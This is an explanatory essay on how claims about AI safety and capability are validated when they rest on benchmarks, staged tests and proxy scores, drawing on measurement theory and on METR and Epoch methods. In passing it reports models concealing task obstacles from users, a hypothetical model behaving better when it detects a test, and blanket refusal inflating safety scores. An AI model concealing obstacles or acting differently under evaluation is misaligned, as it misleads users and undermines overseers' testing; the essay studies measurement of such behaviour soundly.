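# Validating AI safety and capability claims that rest on simulated or proxy measurements

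## Claims about AI systems and the measurements behind them

AI developers, and the researchers, auditors and government institutes that test their systems, make public claims about what those systems can do and how safely they behave. Many of these claims appear in system cards, which are reports of test results that developers publish alongside a new model. Most of the claims rest on indirect measurements, such as a score on a fixed set of questions (a benchmark) or behaviour in a staged setting, and few rest on observing the behaviour in real-world use. Validation means checking whether such measurements support the claims based on them.

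OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of something close to the claim that a model would rarely deceive its users. The tests check whether a model conceals or misrepresents obstacles that kept it from finishing a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section on "blocker deception". According to the card's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model.

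Suppose a developer reports such a result as a number, saying that the model deceives its users 2% of the time. (This example is invented, but the process behind the figure is ordinary.) The developer ran 1,000 tests, and a *grader*, a program or model that scores outputs automatically, read the transcripts and flagged 20 of them using written criteria for what counts as concealment. The tests staged a job, such as updating a spreadsheet, after the testers had removed a file the model needed. Before anyone staged the job, someone decided what counts as deception. That definition includes hiding an obstacle but leaves out flattery, made-up citations and slanted advice, because nobody wrote prompts for those.

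So the developer knows only that one grader flagged 20 of 1,000 reports about obstacles that the testers had planted. Concluding that the model "rarely deceives its users" requires several more assumptions, including how often real tasks run into obstacles. If one real task in ten does, and the model behaves then as it did in the test, the rate over all tasks is 0.2%. For users who hand over long unattended jobs and hit obstacles half the time, it is 1%. The test results can't be used to determine which of these users the claim is about.

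### Targets, proxies and simulations

The *target* is the real-world quantity or behaviour that a claim is about, which in this example is how often the model deceives its users. A *proxy* is something that testers measure instead of the target because it is easier to measure, such as the share of flagged reports. A *simulation* is an artificial setting that imitates the conditions of real use, such as the staged spreadsheet job.

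A proxy is a quantity, while a simulation is a setting in which someone can measure quantities. Some proxies involve no simulation. A score on a multiple-choice virology exam is a proxy for the ability to help in a laboratory, and the number of complaints from real users about false reports would be a proxy for deception. The spreadsheet job is a simulation, and the flag rate measured in it is a proxy. Testers can fix a poor simulation by making the setting more lifelike, but a more lifelike spreadsheet won't help if the grader counts the wrong thing.

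*Verification* is checking that a test or simulation was built and run as specified, for example that the file really was missing, that the grader received the whole transcript, and that all 1,000 runs finished. *Validation* is checking that the results support a stated claim about the target, for a stated use. A test can pass verification and still fail validation. The use matters because a flag rate too crude to forecast how many users will receive a false report may still be good enough to pick the more honest of two models.

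### Why testers rarely measure the target itself

Trusting a model fully would require knowing how it behaves in every situation it might encounter. OpenAI says it relies on proxies because testing all of these situations is impossible. Several more specific obstacles underlie this general one.

Testers can easily miss a rare failure that the public encounters every day. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 0.1% chance of containing even one instance. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce around 100 instances daily.

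Other outcomes are too dangerous to bring about. For example, evaluators can't let a novice attempt a real attack with a pathogen to measure how much a chatbot helped. OpenAI describes a partial substitute for observing real misbehavior by its own models. It gives auditor agents (AI systems that try to make another model misbehave) a lot of computing power to provoke such failures in artificial environments.

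Developers need to answer many questions about a model before release, when it has no users to observe. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which implies about one violation in 2,150 outputs. The estimate started from the observed distribution of conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. The four decimal places reflect how finely OpenAI could do the calculation and have no bearing on whether people would bring the same conversations to the new model.

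Measuring a model's behaviour after release is also difficult. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour in real use, that changes in users and tasks make models harder to compare, and that safeguards that block an action prevent it from seeing what the model would have done without them.

### Validity, sensitivity and specificity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the property its makers say it measures. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then repeats the question with the options London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail the open question will get the multiple-choice version right by elimination, so a correct answer to the second version is weak evidence that someone knows the capital of Laos.

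*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a test score predicts later outcomes outside the test. OpenAI reports that, in a study of whether models respect warnings, models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in live use, although some respected warnings more often in live use than in comparable test cases. The scores therefore had some predictive validity for comparing models, but less for estimating how often a particular model would misbehave.

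*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 judge each of its own conversations for possible misuse. The model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%, so its sensitivity was 78% and its specificity was 99%. A "true case" here is any conversation that the stronger classifier flagged, so that classifier's mistakes affect both figures.

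Sensitivity can also describe a whole assessment. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. METR pointed to some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and took this as a sign that similar behaviour might remain undetected.

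### How benchmark makers measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark makers connect their scores to their claims. They started with 46,114 articles published through 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search, screening by an AI model and review by human experts narrowed these to 445 articles that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its makers concluded.

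Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the property they were measuring. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, because properties such as "harmlessness" have many possible definitions or no clear one, which leaves only about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely agreed definition. Of the articles, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

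The way testers choose questions can limit the claims a score supports. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses a mathematics exam students take without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict its performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results, though these take almost no effort to add. In the invented deception test, 20 flags in 1,000 runs are compatible (at the usual 95% level) with an underlying rate anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.1%. With 2 flags in 100 runs, the range is about 0.6% to 7%, and a rival model with 5 flags in 100 could well be no worse. Small gaps between models are common. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis of 60 widely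 used benchmarks, of which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores were so close that the differences meant little.

The percentages in Bean and colleagues are not very precise. Two experts coded the same article for a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap over statistical tests is wide enough that it would remain despite a fair amount of coding error. The review also covers only conference papers, not the tests that companies run in-house.

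*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, first posted in January 2026 and since revised) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% relied on isolated single-turn interactions, in which the model receives one prompt and gives one reply. About 81% tested only for risks that their makers had defined in advance. In 79%, the main or only result was a pass-or-fail rate, under which a mildly rude answer and usable instructions for a weapon can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those had a principled reason for where the lines were drawn.

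Yu and colleagues call the usual way of measuring such claims a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Researchers turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts or scenarios, then turn the model's outputs into a number, such as the share of prompts it refused. In the deception example, planted obstacles stood in for deception, and the flag rate was the resulting number. Each step can lose part of the original idea. Halving a toxicity score, for example, may not halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the score relates to harm.

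One of their remedies is to weight each failure rate by how often the matter comes up in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

The paper applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small Anthropic model, with prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of the benchmark's self-harm prompts and 84.8% of its sexual content prompts, so its failure rates were 2.2% and 15.2%, a factor of seven apart. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real queries and sexual content requests 5.93%. Multiplying failure rate by prevalence gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries and 1 unrefused sexual content request in 110, a factor of about 800 apart. (The paper prints a smaller product for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs.) The result is closer than the benchmark failure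 rate to something that happens to people, but it is still a proxy, because it treats every unrefused request as a failure and assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts.

The LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies' reports on dangerous capabilities usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe. The missing explanation is the argument that links the proxy (test results) to the target (safety), and running more tests of the same kind would not supply it.

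### Anthropic's recommendations of November 2026

In *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Anthropic separates safety tests from capability tests. A safety test measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, based on how likely a response is to lead to harm and how severe that harm would be. It covers innocent requests that carry a high risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug, as well as requests from people who want something harmful.

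By this definition, the refusal rate, the most common safety score, is an inadequate measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score very well on a refusal test but leave a person in crisis without help. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic therefore wants testers to measure two failures together, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

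Anthropic also recommends testing models in longer conversations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* repeats Anthropic's example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an effort to find a partner for a recently widowed relative, without asking any single question that looks alarming. In the recommended test, an AI model plays the user and reacts to each answer, and the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Scores from such a test are not comparable with single-turn scores. If each of ten replies had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, about 18% of conversations would fail.

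An AI model that plays the user is a *stand-in*, a substitute for a part of reality that the test cannot include. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for grant applicants, calls simulated users useful but imperfect and asks for a check against real usage where possible. It also asks researchers to test a model through the interface their claim is about, rather than, for example, measuring the risk of a consumer chatbot through the programming interface for developers. As a rough guide, it suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and 1,000 for simpler single-turn ones. By the arithmetic above, 100 items are enough to tell a good model from a bad one, but seldom enough to tell two good models apart.

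Safety tests can themselves be hazardous, because testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to see its baseline behaviour. Ryan reports that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access and added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still need it. The precaution seems reasonable, but testing without internet access is less realistic when the claim is about a model that will have it in use.

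The company names three priorities for developers who can't do everything at once: defining what the test should measure before running it, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting the uncertainty of the results.

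## What it means to validate a simulation or a proxy

Whether a test is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two claims that someone might make if an AI system solves most of the problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The modest claim is that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. The much bolder one is that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The same score is reasonable evidence for the first claim, though that claim needs some checking too, since the olympiad sticks to school mathematics and linear algebra is usually a university course. The score is weak evidence for the second claim, because human-level reasoning includes common sense and adaptability that olympiad problems don't require.

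Cronbach and Meehl wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Testers validate a claim they draw from a test, for a stated use.

Salaudeen and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The tester first asks whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly (such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook), or a construct, which is an abstract property such as mathematical reasoning. The tester then asks whether the claim concerns the property that the test measured or a different one. If it is different, the tester may infer directly from a system's success on olympiad problems that it will solve textbook problems, or may first infer that it can reason mathematically and then conclude that it will solve textbook problems. The claim needs more evidence as the gap between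 it and the measurement widens.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws on the review by Bean and colleagues to reach a harsher conclusion, that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading. That seems too strong. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that olympiad accuracy can support a narrower claim even when it fails as a measure of reasoning. The paper's complaint about overselling is more convincing, because narrowing the claim would often fix that problem.

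### From score to decision in four steps

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, divides the argument from a test score to a decision into four inferences. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, lists them as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications (the decision itself). Anyone who wants to rely on a score has to state the assumptions behind each inference and then test them.

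The invented deception test can go through all four. In that test, a model wrote 1,000 reports, each on a job that testers had sabotaged, and a grader flagged 20 of the reports. Suppose an accounting firm gives this model 500 month-end jobs every month and has an employee check each report. The firm wants to know whether it can stop checking.

Scoring turns what the model wrote into a flag or no flag. The evidence for this step comes from people who read a sample of the same transcripts, both flagged and unflagged, without seeing the grader's verdicts. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer with examples of evidence for Kane's steps, also lists the selection and training of raters as evidence for this step. The usual objection is that the grader counts the wrong things. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest reports, about 10 of the 20 flags would be false.

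Generalisation is the inference from these 1,000 runs to all the runs the testers could have staged in the same way. It needs a sensible sampling plan, enough cases, and results that are consistent across cases and raters. Critics mostly object that the cases are too few or too alike. Suppose the testers wrote 50 scenarios and ran each one 20 times, and all 20 flags came from a single scenario. The range of 1.3% to 3.1% for the underlying rate no longer holds, because it was calculated as if the runs were independent. The testers have found one bad scenario in 50, which is compatible with about 0.4% to 10% of scenarios being bad.

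Extrapolation means applying results from staged jobs to the firm's own jobs. The best evidence for it would be a second measurement from real use, such as a careful audit of several thousand past reports. Before release, a developer can get closer to real use by starting from conversations that people had with an earlier model (deployment simulation). Most of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used neither method, so this step often has no evidence. The standard objection is that real jobs differ from staged ones. The testers removed one file and left everything else in order, whereas a real month-end job may lack six invoices and have a manager waiting for good news. We can't tell from the staged runs whether the model would conceal more or less in those conditions.

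Whether to stop checking reports depends partly on facts that no test of the model can supply, such as how often jobs hit an obstacle and how much an unnoticed false report costs. Suppose the score carries over and half of the firm's jobs hit an obstacle, so that 1% of its reports conceal one. If checking a report costs $30 and an unnoticed false report costs $2,000 to put right, the firm breaks even when 1.5% of reports are false (30 ÷ 2,000). At 1% it saves money by no longer checking, but the margin is thin. If the true flag rate were 3.1%, the top of its range, 1.55% of reports would be false and the firm would lose slightly by not checking. A hospital pharmacy where each unnoticed false report costs $20,000 breaks even at 0.15%, so it should keep checking.

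People who object to this step usually object to the threshold. Whoever set it may have done so after seeing the scores, or may have ignored harm to people who had no say, such as the firm's clients. Thresholds can also have legal effects. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and developers of models in the riskier class have many more obligations.

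### Three accounts of construct validity

Kane's steps don't define deception, and the firm may mean something different by it than the people who wrote the grader's criteria. Psychologists have three main accounts of what makes a score a measure of an abstract property like deception.

Cronbach and Meehl were writing about personality tests, which often had no accepted measure to be checked against. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a system of lawful relations that connects it to other constructs and to things people can observe. In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Of these two explanations, only anxiety predicts the rest of the pattern: the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers'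 ratings of how tense a student is, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims.

The correlations also allow a rough calculation, because the square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Then at least 16% of the variation in scores, leaving aside random error, is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that does require creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share, which puts that share between 36% and 84%. The same calculation applies to a deception score. If the score correlated 0.50 with the length of the model's reports, and length had no bearing on honesty, at least 25% of the variation would be systematic error.

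A proxy can become more trustworthy than the measurement that first supported it. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, the idea of temperature began with some objects feeling hotter than others. Mercury columns expanded roughly in step with that feeling but gave more regular results, and people now trust the thermometer when it disagrees with touch.

Samuel Messick, starting in 1989, and later Kane asked instead whether the evidence justifies how people interpret and use a score. This is the inferential account, and the four steps put it into practice. Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as relevant to its validity.

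Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, propose a simpler definition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Correlation isn't enough, as Borsboom illustrates with a bathroom scale, which doesn't measure height even though tall people tend to be heavy. This definition makes validity a property of the test, but always for measuring some attribute, so it conflicts less than it seems to with the idea that nobody validates a test alone. The claim that differences in honesty cause differences in the flag rate, for example, still needs evidence.

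Suppose that flag rates across 30 models closely track other measures of dishonesty and don't track anything they shouldn't. Cronbach and Meehl would consider this most of what is needed to show that the flag rate is a valid measure. Kane would ask whether it is enough to let the accounting firm stop checking. Borsboom would ask whether a tendency to mislead exists in models at all, and whether it raises the flag rate.

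### Freiesleben's case for networks in AI

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that AI researchers should start from Cronbach and Meehl. He objects to the causal account because nobody can yet say what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving like something that reasons. Researchers who look inside models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers, but nothing comparable for a broad capability. Freiesleben still thinks it would be too restrictive to stop talking about language models' capabilities altogether, since such talk helps people describe and predict what models do.

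He objects to the inferential account because it focuses on what people may conclude from a score and helps little in working out what the score measures. Kane grants that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

Borsboom objects to networks mainly because those in psychology are too loose to single out any one construct. Freiesleben replies that this may be a problem in practice rather than in principle. Psychologists can seldom give the same people dozens of tests, but researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same language model.

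Freiesleben uses reasoning as his worked example. He suggests that a researcher start with a theory such as Cattell–Horn–Carroll, a well-supported account of human cognitive abilities that places narrow tasks under broad capabilities and a general factor above them. The researcher builds a benchmark for each task, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, and checks that it covers the task, gives results similar to those of rival benchmarks and predicts the outcomes users care about. A weighted average of the task scores gives the reasoning score. The researcher then compares many models to see whether reasoning scores rise with working memory scores, as the theory predicts, and whether they are unrelated to emotional intelligence.

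Benchmark results may not fit a theory of human minds. For example, some studies suggest that language models can do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. Either the benchmarks are poor or the theory doesn't suit language models, and the data alone aren't enough to tell which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design has few established validation practices.

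The most awkward problem for this programme is circularity. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical benchmark, "IntelliBench", whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. If the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the agreement counts against IntelliBench. All of them may be measuring some mixture of model size and quantity of training data. For example, two tests that each correlate 0.8 with model size, and otherwise have nothing in common, will correlate 0.64 with each other. Freiesleben's check for unrelated capabilities should catch this, since emotional intelligence scores would rise with size too. But if nearly all scores rise with size, both good and bad benchmarks will fail the check.

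Defenders of the causal account can answer this well with an experiment, which is easier to run in AI than in psychology. Developers can train a copy of a model to conceal obstacles more often, change as little else as possible, and see whether the flag rate rises. A rise would be evidence that the score responds to the behaviour, which agreement between leaderboards can't provide, though it wouldn't prove that the model has a trait of deceptiveness in any deep sense. Cronbach and Meehl also counted experimental interventions as evidence, so a good network could include this one.

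Kane's side can reply that many decisions don't need the construct at all. If the accounting firm wants to know how many of its reports will hide a missing file, it can define what counts as hiding, audit a sample and count. Freiesleben accepts that inferential frameworks have worked for narrower properties, and he mentions proposals to treat the three accounts as complementary. That seems right, because the firm can support its claim without a network, while a claim such as "this model is honest" needs one, preferably with interventions in it. Otherwise nobody knows what would count against the claim that the model is honest.

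### Confirmed, but never proved

Earth scientists were already arguing in the early 1990s about whether simulations can be validated. Government agencies were using computer models to judge, among other things, whether a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would be safe. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify or validate such a model. They used these words in a stronger sense than software testers do. For them, verifying a model means showing that it is true, and calling a model "validated" implies that it represents reality accurately.

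Their argument starts with a scholar who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and revise a paper. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete, and no one could have listed every exception in advance, because her life is an open system, meaning that things outside the statement can affect it. Now suppose a visitor finds her working at home and concludes that it must be raining. This is a fallacy, since she might have stayed in on a sunny day. Scientists make the same mistake if they treat a model's match with the data as proof that the model is correct. A different model could have matched the data equally well, or two errors in the model may have cancelled out.

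A match between a model's predictions and observations can *confirm* the model, making it more probable that the ideas behind it are sound. More matches, and more varied ones, confirm it more strongly, but confirmation is always partial. Modellers also tend to adjust a model until it fits, which makes the fit weaker evidence. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared earlier hydrological predictions with what later happened, and none of the models had predicted accurately. They added that the same limits no doubt apply to many models in artificial intelligence. A staged deception test is an open system in their sense, since users can bring tasks and tools that the testers never thought of.

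Parker (2017), in *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models*, argues that confirmation of this kind still tests the wrong hypothesis. Modellers usually know that a model contains simplifications and falsehoods, so it is odd to ask whether the data confirm it. They can instead test whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Parker later argued that a model's adequacy depends on who uses it, by what method and in what circumstances, as well as on how closely it resembles the system it represents.

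*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a conference talk, describes a clear case from climate science. A new generation of climate models, if weighted equally, would have implied substantially more warming than decades of earlier research had. After investigating, scientists gave some of the models less weight or none when estimating future warming, but did not reduce their weight when estimating some other variables. They did this without having to judge those models good or bad overall.

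Judging by purpose also has weaknesses. Oreskes and colleagues objected to an early version of the idea in the Yucca Mountain work, where the purpose was compliance with federal regulations, because it assumes that the regulations are adequate. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for purpose may be a poor tool for evaluation when the people who produce data are separate from the people who use them. AI benchmarks are often in this position, because their makers publish a score and can't know what a hospital or an accounting firm will later use it for.

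### When the ranking is right and the rates are wrong

Suppose the staged test flags model A in 2% of runs and model B in 4%. The accounting firm uses both for a year, audits the jobs that hit an obstacle, and finds that A concealed the obstacle in 0.2% of them and B in 0.3%. The simulation ranked the two models correctly, but its rates were ten times too high for A and about thirteen times too high for B.

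Oreskes and colleagues would say that the test misrepresents real use, and that the mismatch doesn't show whether the grader, the staging or something else caused it. They would count the correct ranking as some confirmation. That confirmation is very weak, because a coin toss would rank two models correctly half the time. Ranking five models correctly would be much stronger confirmation, because there are 120 possible orders.

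Parker's approach is more useful because it separates the purposes. The test is inadequate for forecasting how many false reports the firm will receive, but it may be adequate for picking the more honest model. Deciding which model to buy is a third purpose. Over 10,000 jobs with obstacles, the test implies that B will produce 200 more false reports than A, but in real use the difference is 10. If each false report costs the firm $2,000, A appears to be worth $400,000 more than B based on the test, but is really worth only $20,000 more. If A's price is $100,000 higher, a firm that trusts the test's rates will wrongly buy A, even though the test ranked the models correctly.

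Whether the test would rank another pair of models correctly depends on why its rates were off, so Parker's approach needs the kind of explanation that Oreskes and colleagues were asking about. If planted obstacles inflate every model's rate by a factor of between ten and thirteen, the test will, apart from sampling error, correctly order any two models whose true rates differ by more than about a third, but it could reverse closer pairs. If a new model can tell staged jobs from real ones and behaves better in the staged ones, the factor could be less than one, and the test might rank that model first even if it is the worst.

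## Comparing a proxy with an independent measurement

The accounting firm could see that the staged test got the ranking right and the rates wrong only because it had audited real jobs. The audit was an *independent measurement*, a second measurement of the same target whose errors come from a different source. The staged test can mislead because planted obstacles differ from real ones, while a tired employee doing an audit may overlook false reports. These faults are unrelated, so if the two measurements had agreed, the most likely explanation would have been that both were about right.

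A measurement can be independent of the proxy with respect to one kind of error but not another. If the firm has a second AI model grade the same 1,000 transcripts, agreement between the graders is some evidence against careless grading, but it can't rule out errors caused by the staging, because both graders read reports about the same planted obstacles. If employees audit real jobs using the grader's written criteria, the audit will miss whatever the criteria leave out.

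Two measurements can agree in rank, in level or in change over time. Suppose a benchmark indicates that AI agents could do four-hour jobs last year and can do 16-hour jobs now, while records of real work put the figures at 24 and 96 minutes. The levels differ by a factor of ten, but both measurements show fourfold growth. If the real figure had risen from 24 minutes to only 34, this year's agents would still rank above last year's on both measurements, but a forecast of real work based on the benchmark's growth would be far too high.

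### How noise and shared errors distort a correlation

Researchers often summarise agreement as a correlation, which ignores level entirely: if every benchmark score were ten times too high, the correlation with real use would stay the same. Random error, on the other hand, lowers a correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula for this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

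observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measurement × reliability of second)

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models rather than chance. Suppose a deception test has a reliability of 0.8, and the audit, which finds only a handful of false reports per model, has a reliability of 0.5. If the true correlation is 0.9, the firm will observe a correlation of about 0.57 (0.9 × √0.4) and may reject a good test. Even if the true correlation were 1, the observed correlation would be only about 0.63.

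Dividing 0.57 by 0.63 recovers the true correlation only if the reliabilities are right. Estimating the audit's reliability at 0.35, for example, would give a corrected correlation of 1.08, which is impossible.

Reliability also depends on which models are being compared. If random error has a standard deviation of about 2 points and the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, reliability is 0.9 (36 ÷ (36 + 4)). Among the top few models, whose true scores might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, reliability falls to 0.5. A test can therefore track real use well across models from a five-year period but give little help in choosing between the two best current models.

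The formula assumes that the errors of the two measurements are unrelated. If they aren't, the observed correlation can be too high. For example, if 30% of the variation in each of two scores comes from a grader's preference for long answers, the scores will correlate 0.30 even if they have nothing else in common. Correcting for attenuation would then raise a correlation that was already inflated.

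### Why agreement among benchmarks is weak evidence

Benchmarks can agree with one another simply because larger models do better on nearly all of them, as in the IntelliBench example. The research group Epoch AI makes use of this pattern to merge many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which Epoch also uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

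score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit better scores 73%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores.

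Ho and colleagues fitted a single capability scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the scale can still compare two models that share no benchmark. They acknowledge that one number can't really capture a model's capabilities. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

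To check the scale, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a software task AI agents can manage. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both measurements and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. However, the time horizon is itself a benchmark of tasks that a program can score, so the two measurements share many possible errors. A close fit also doesn't show that a benchmark measures software engineering. FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, accounted for 97% of the variation, although Ho and colleagues point out that this figure is based on only about ten models. The scale is useful for comparing models across benchmarks, but its fit with the time horizon is little evidence about real work.

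Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied what benchmarks have in common using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The average correlation between two subtasks was 0.64. In a standard factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. Larger models scored higher on this factor, and Kearns argues that it is a proxy for size and shouldn't be treated as a measure of general ability.

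Kearns's evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, leaving about half unexplained by size. After he removed what size alone could predict, the subtasks still had an average correlation of 0.48. The remaining correlation might reflect real ability, skill at multiple-choice questions, or exposure to the answers during training, and we can't tell which from these scores.

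Kearns then built a model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. The dominant factor split into two of similar importance. But it also split when he left size out and changed only the assumed shape of the relation between capability and score, so the split isn't evidence about size. His model predicted unseen subtasks with a lower average error than a method much like Epoch's predecessors (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask.

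A merged scale can also measure how fast models improve. Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic's own merged index gave 1.9 times. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't remove that error.

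Anthropic also had an independent measurement with different errors, but it was too poor to settle anything. In informal staff polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the agent should succeed half the time. The agent is usually several times faster than the expert on tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean that it works for two hours.

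METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve, which amounts to:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(horizon ÷ task length))

β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6 and the horizon is four hours, the agent should complete half of all four-hour tasks, about 35% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of 48-minute tasks. The curve doesn't show how much success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the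 rest.

METR's estimates have wide error bars, which it calculates by repeatedly resampling its tasks at random and refitting the curve. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note for METR, one of the method's main authors writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one.

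The same note lists other limits. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require seeing and operating a computer screen. METR estimates task lengths only from experts' successful attempts, and using the ordinary average of their times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. Developers also train models heavily on tasks that a program can score, so models may do better on METR's tasks than on comparable real work, which tends to be messier.

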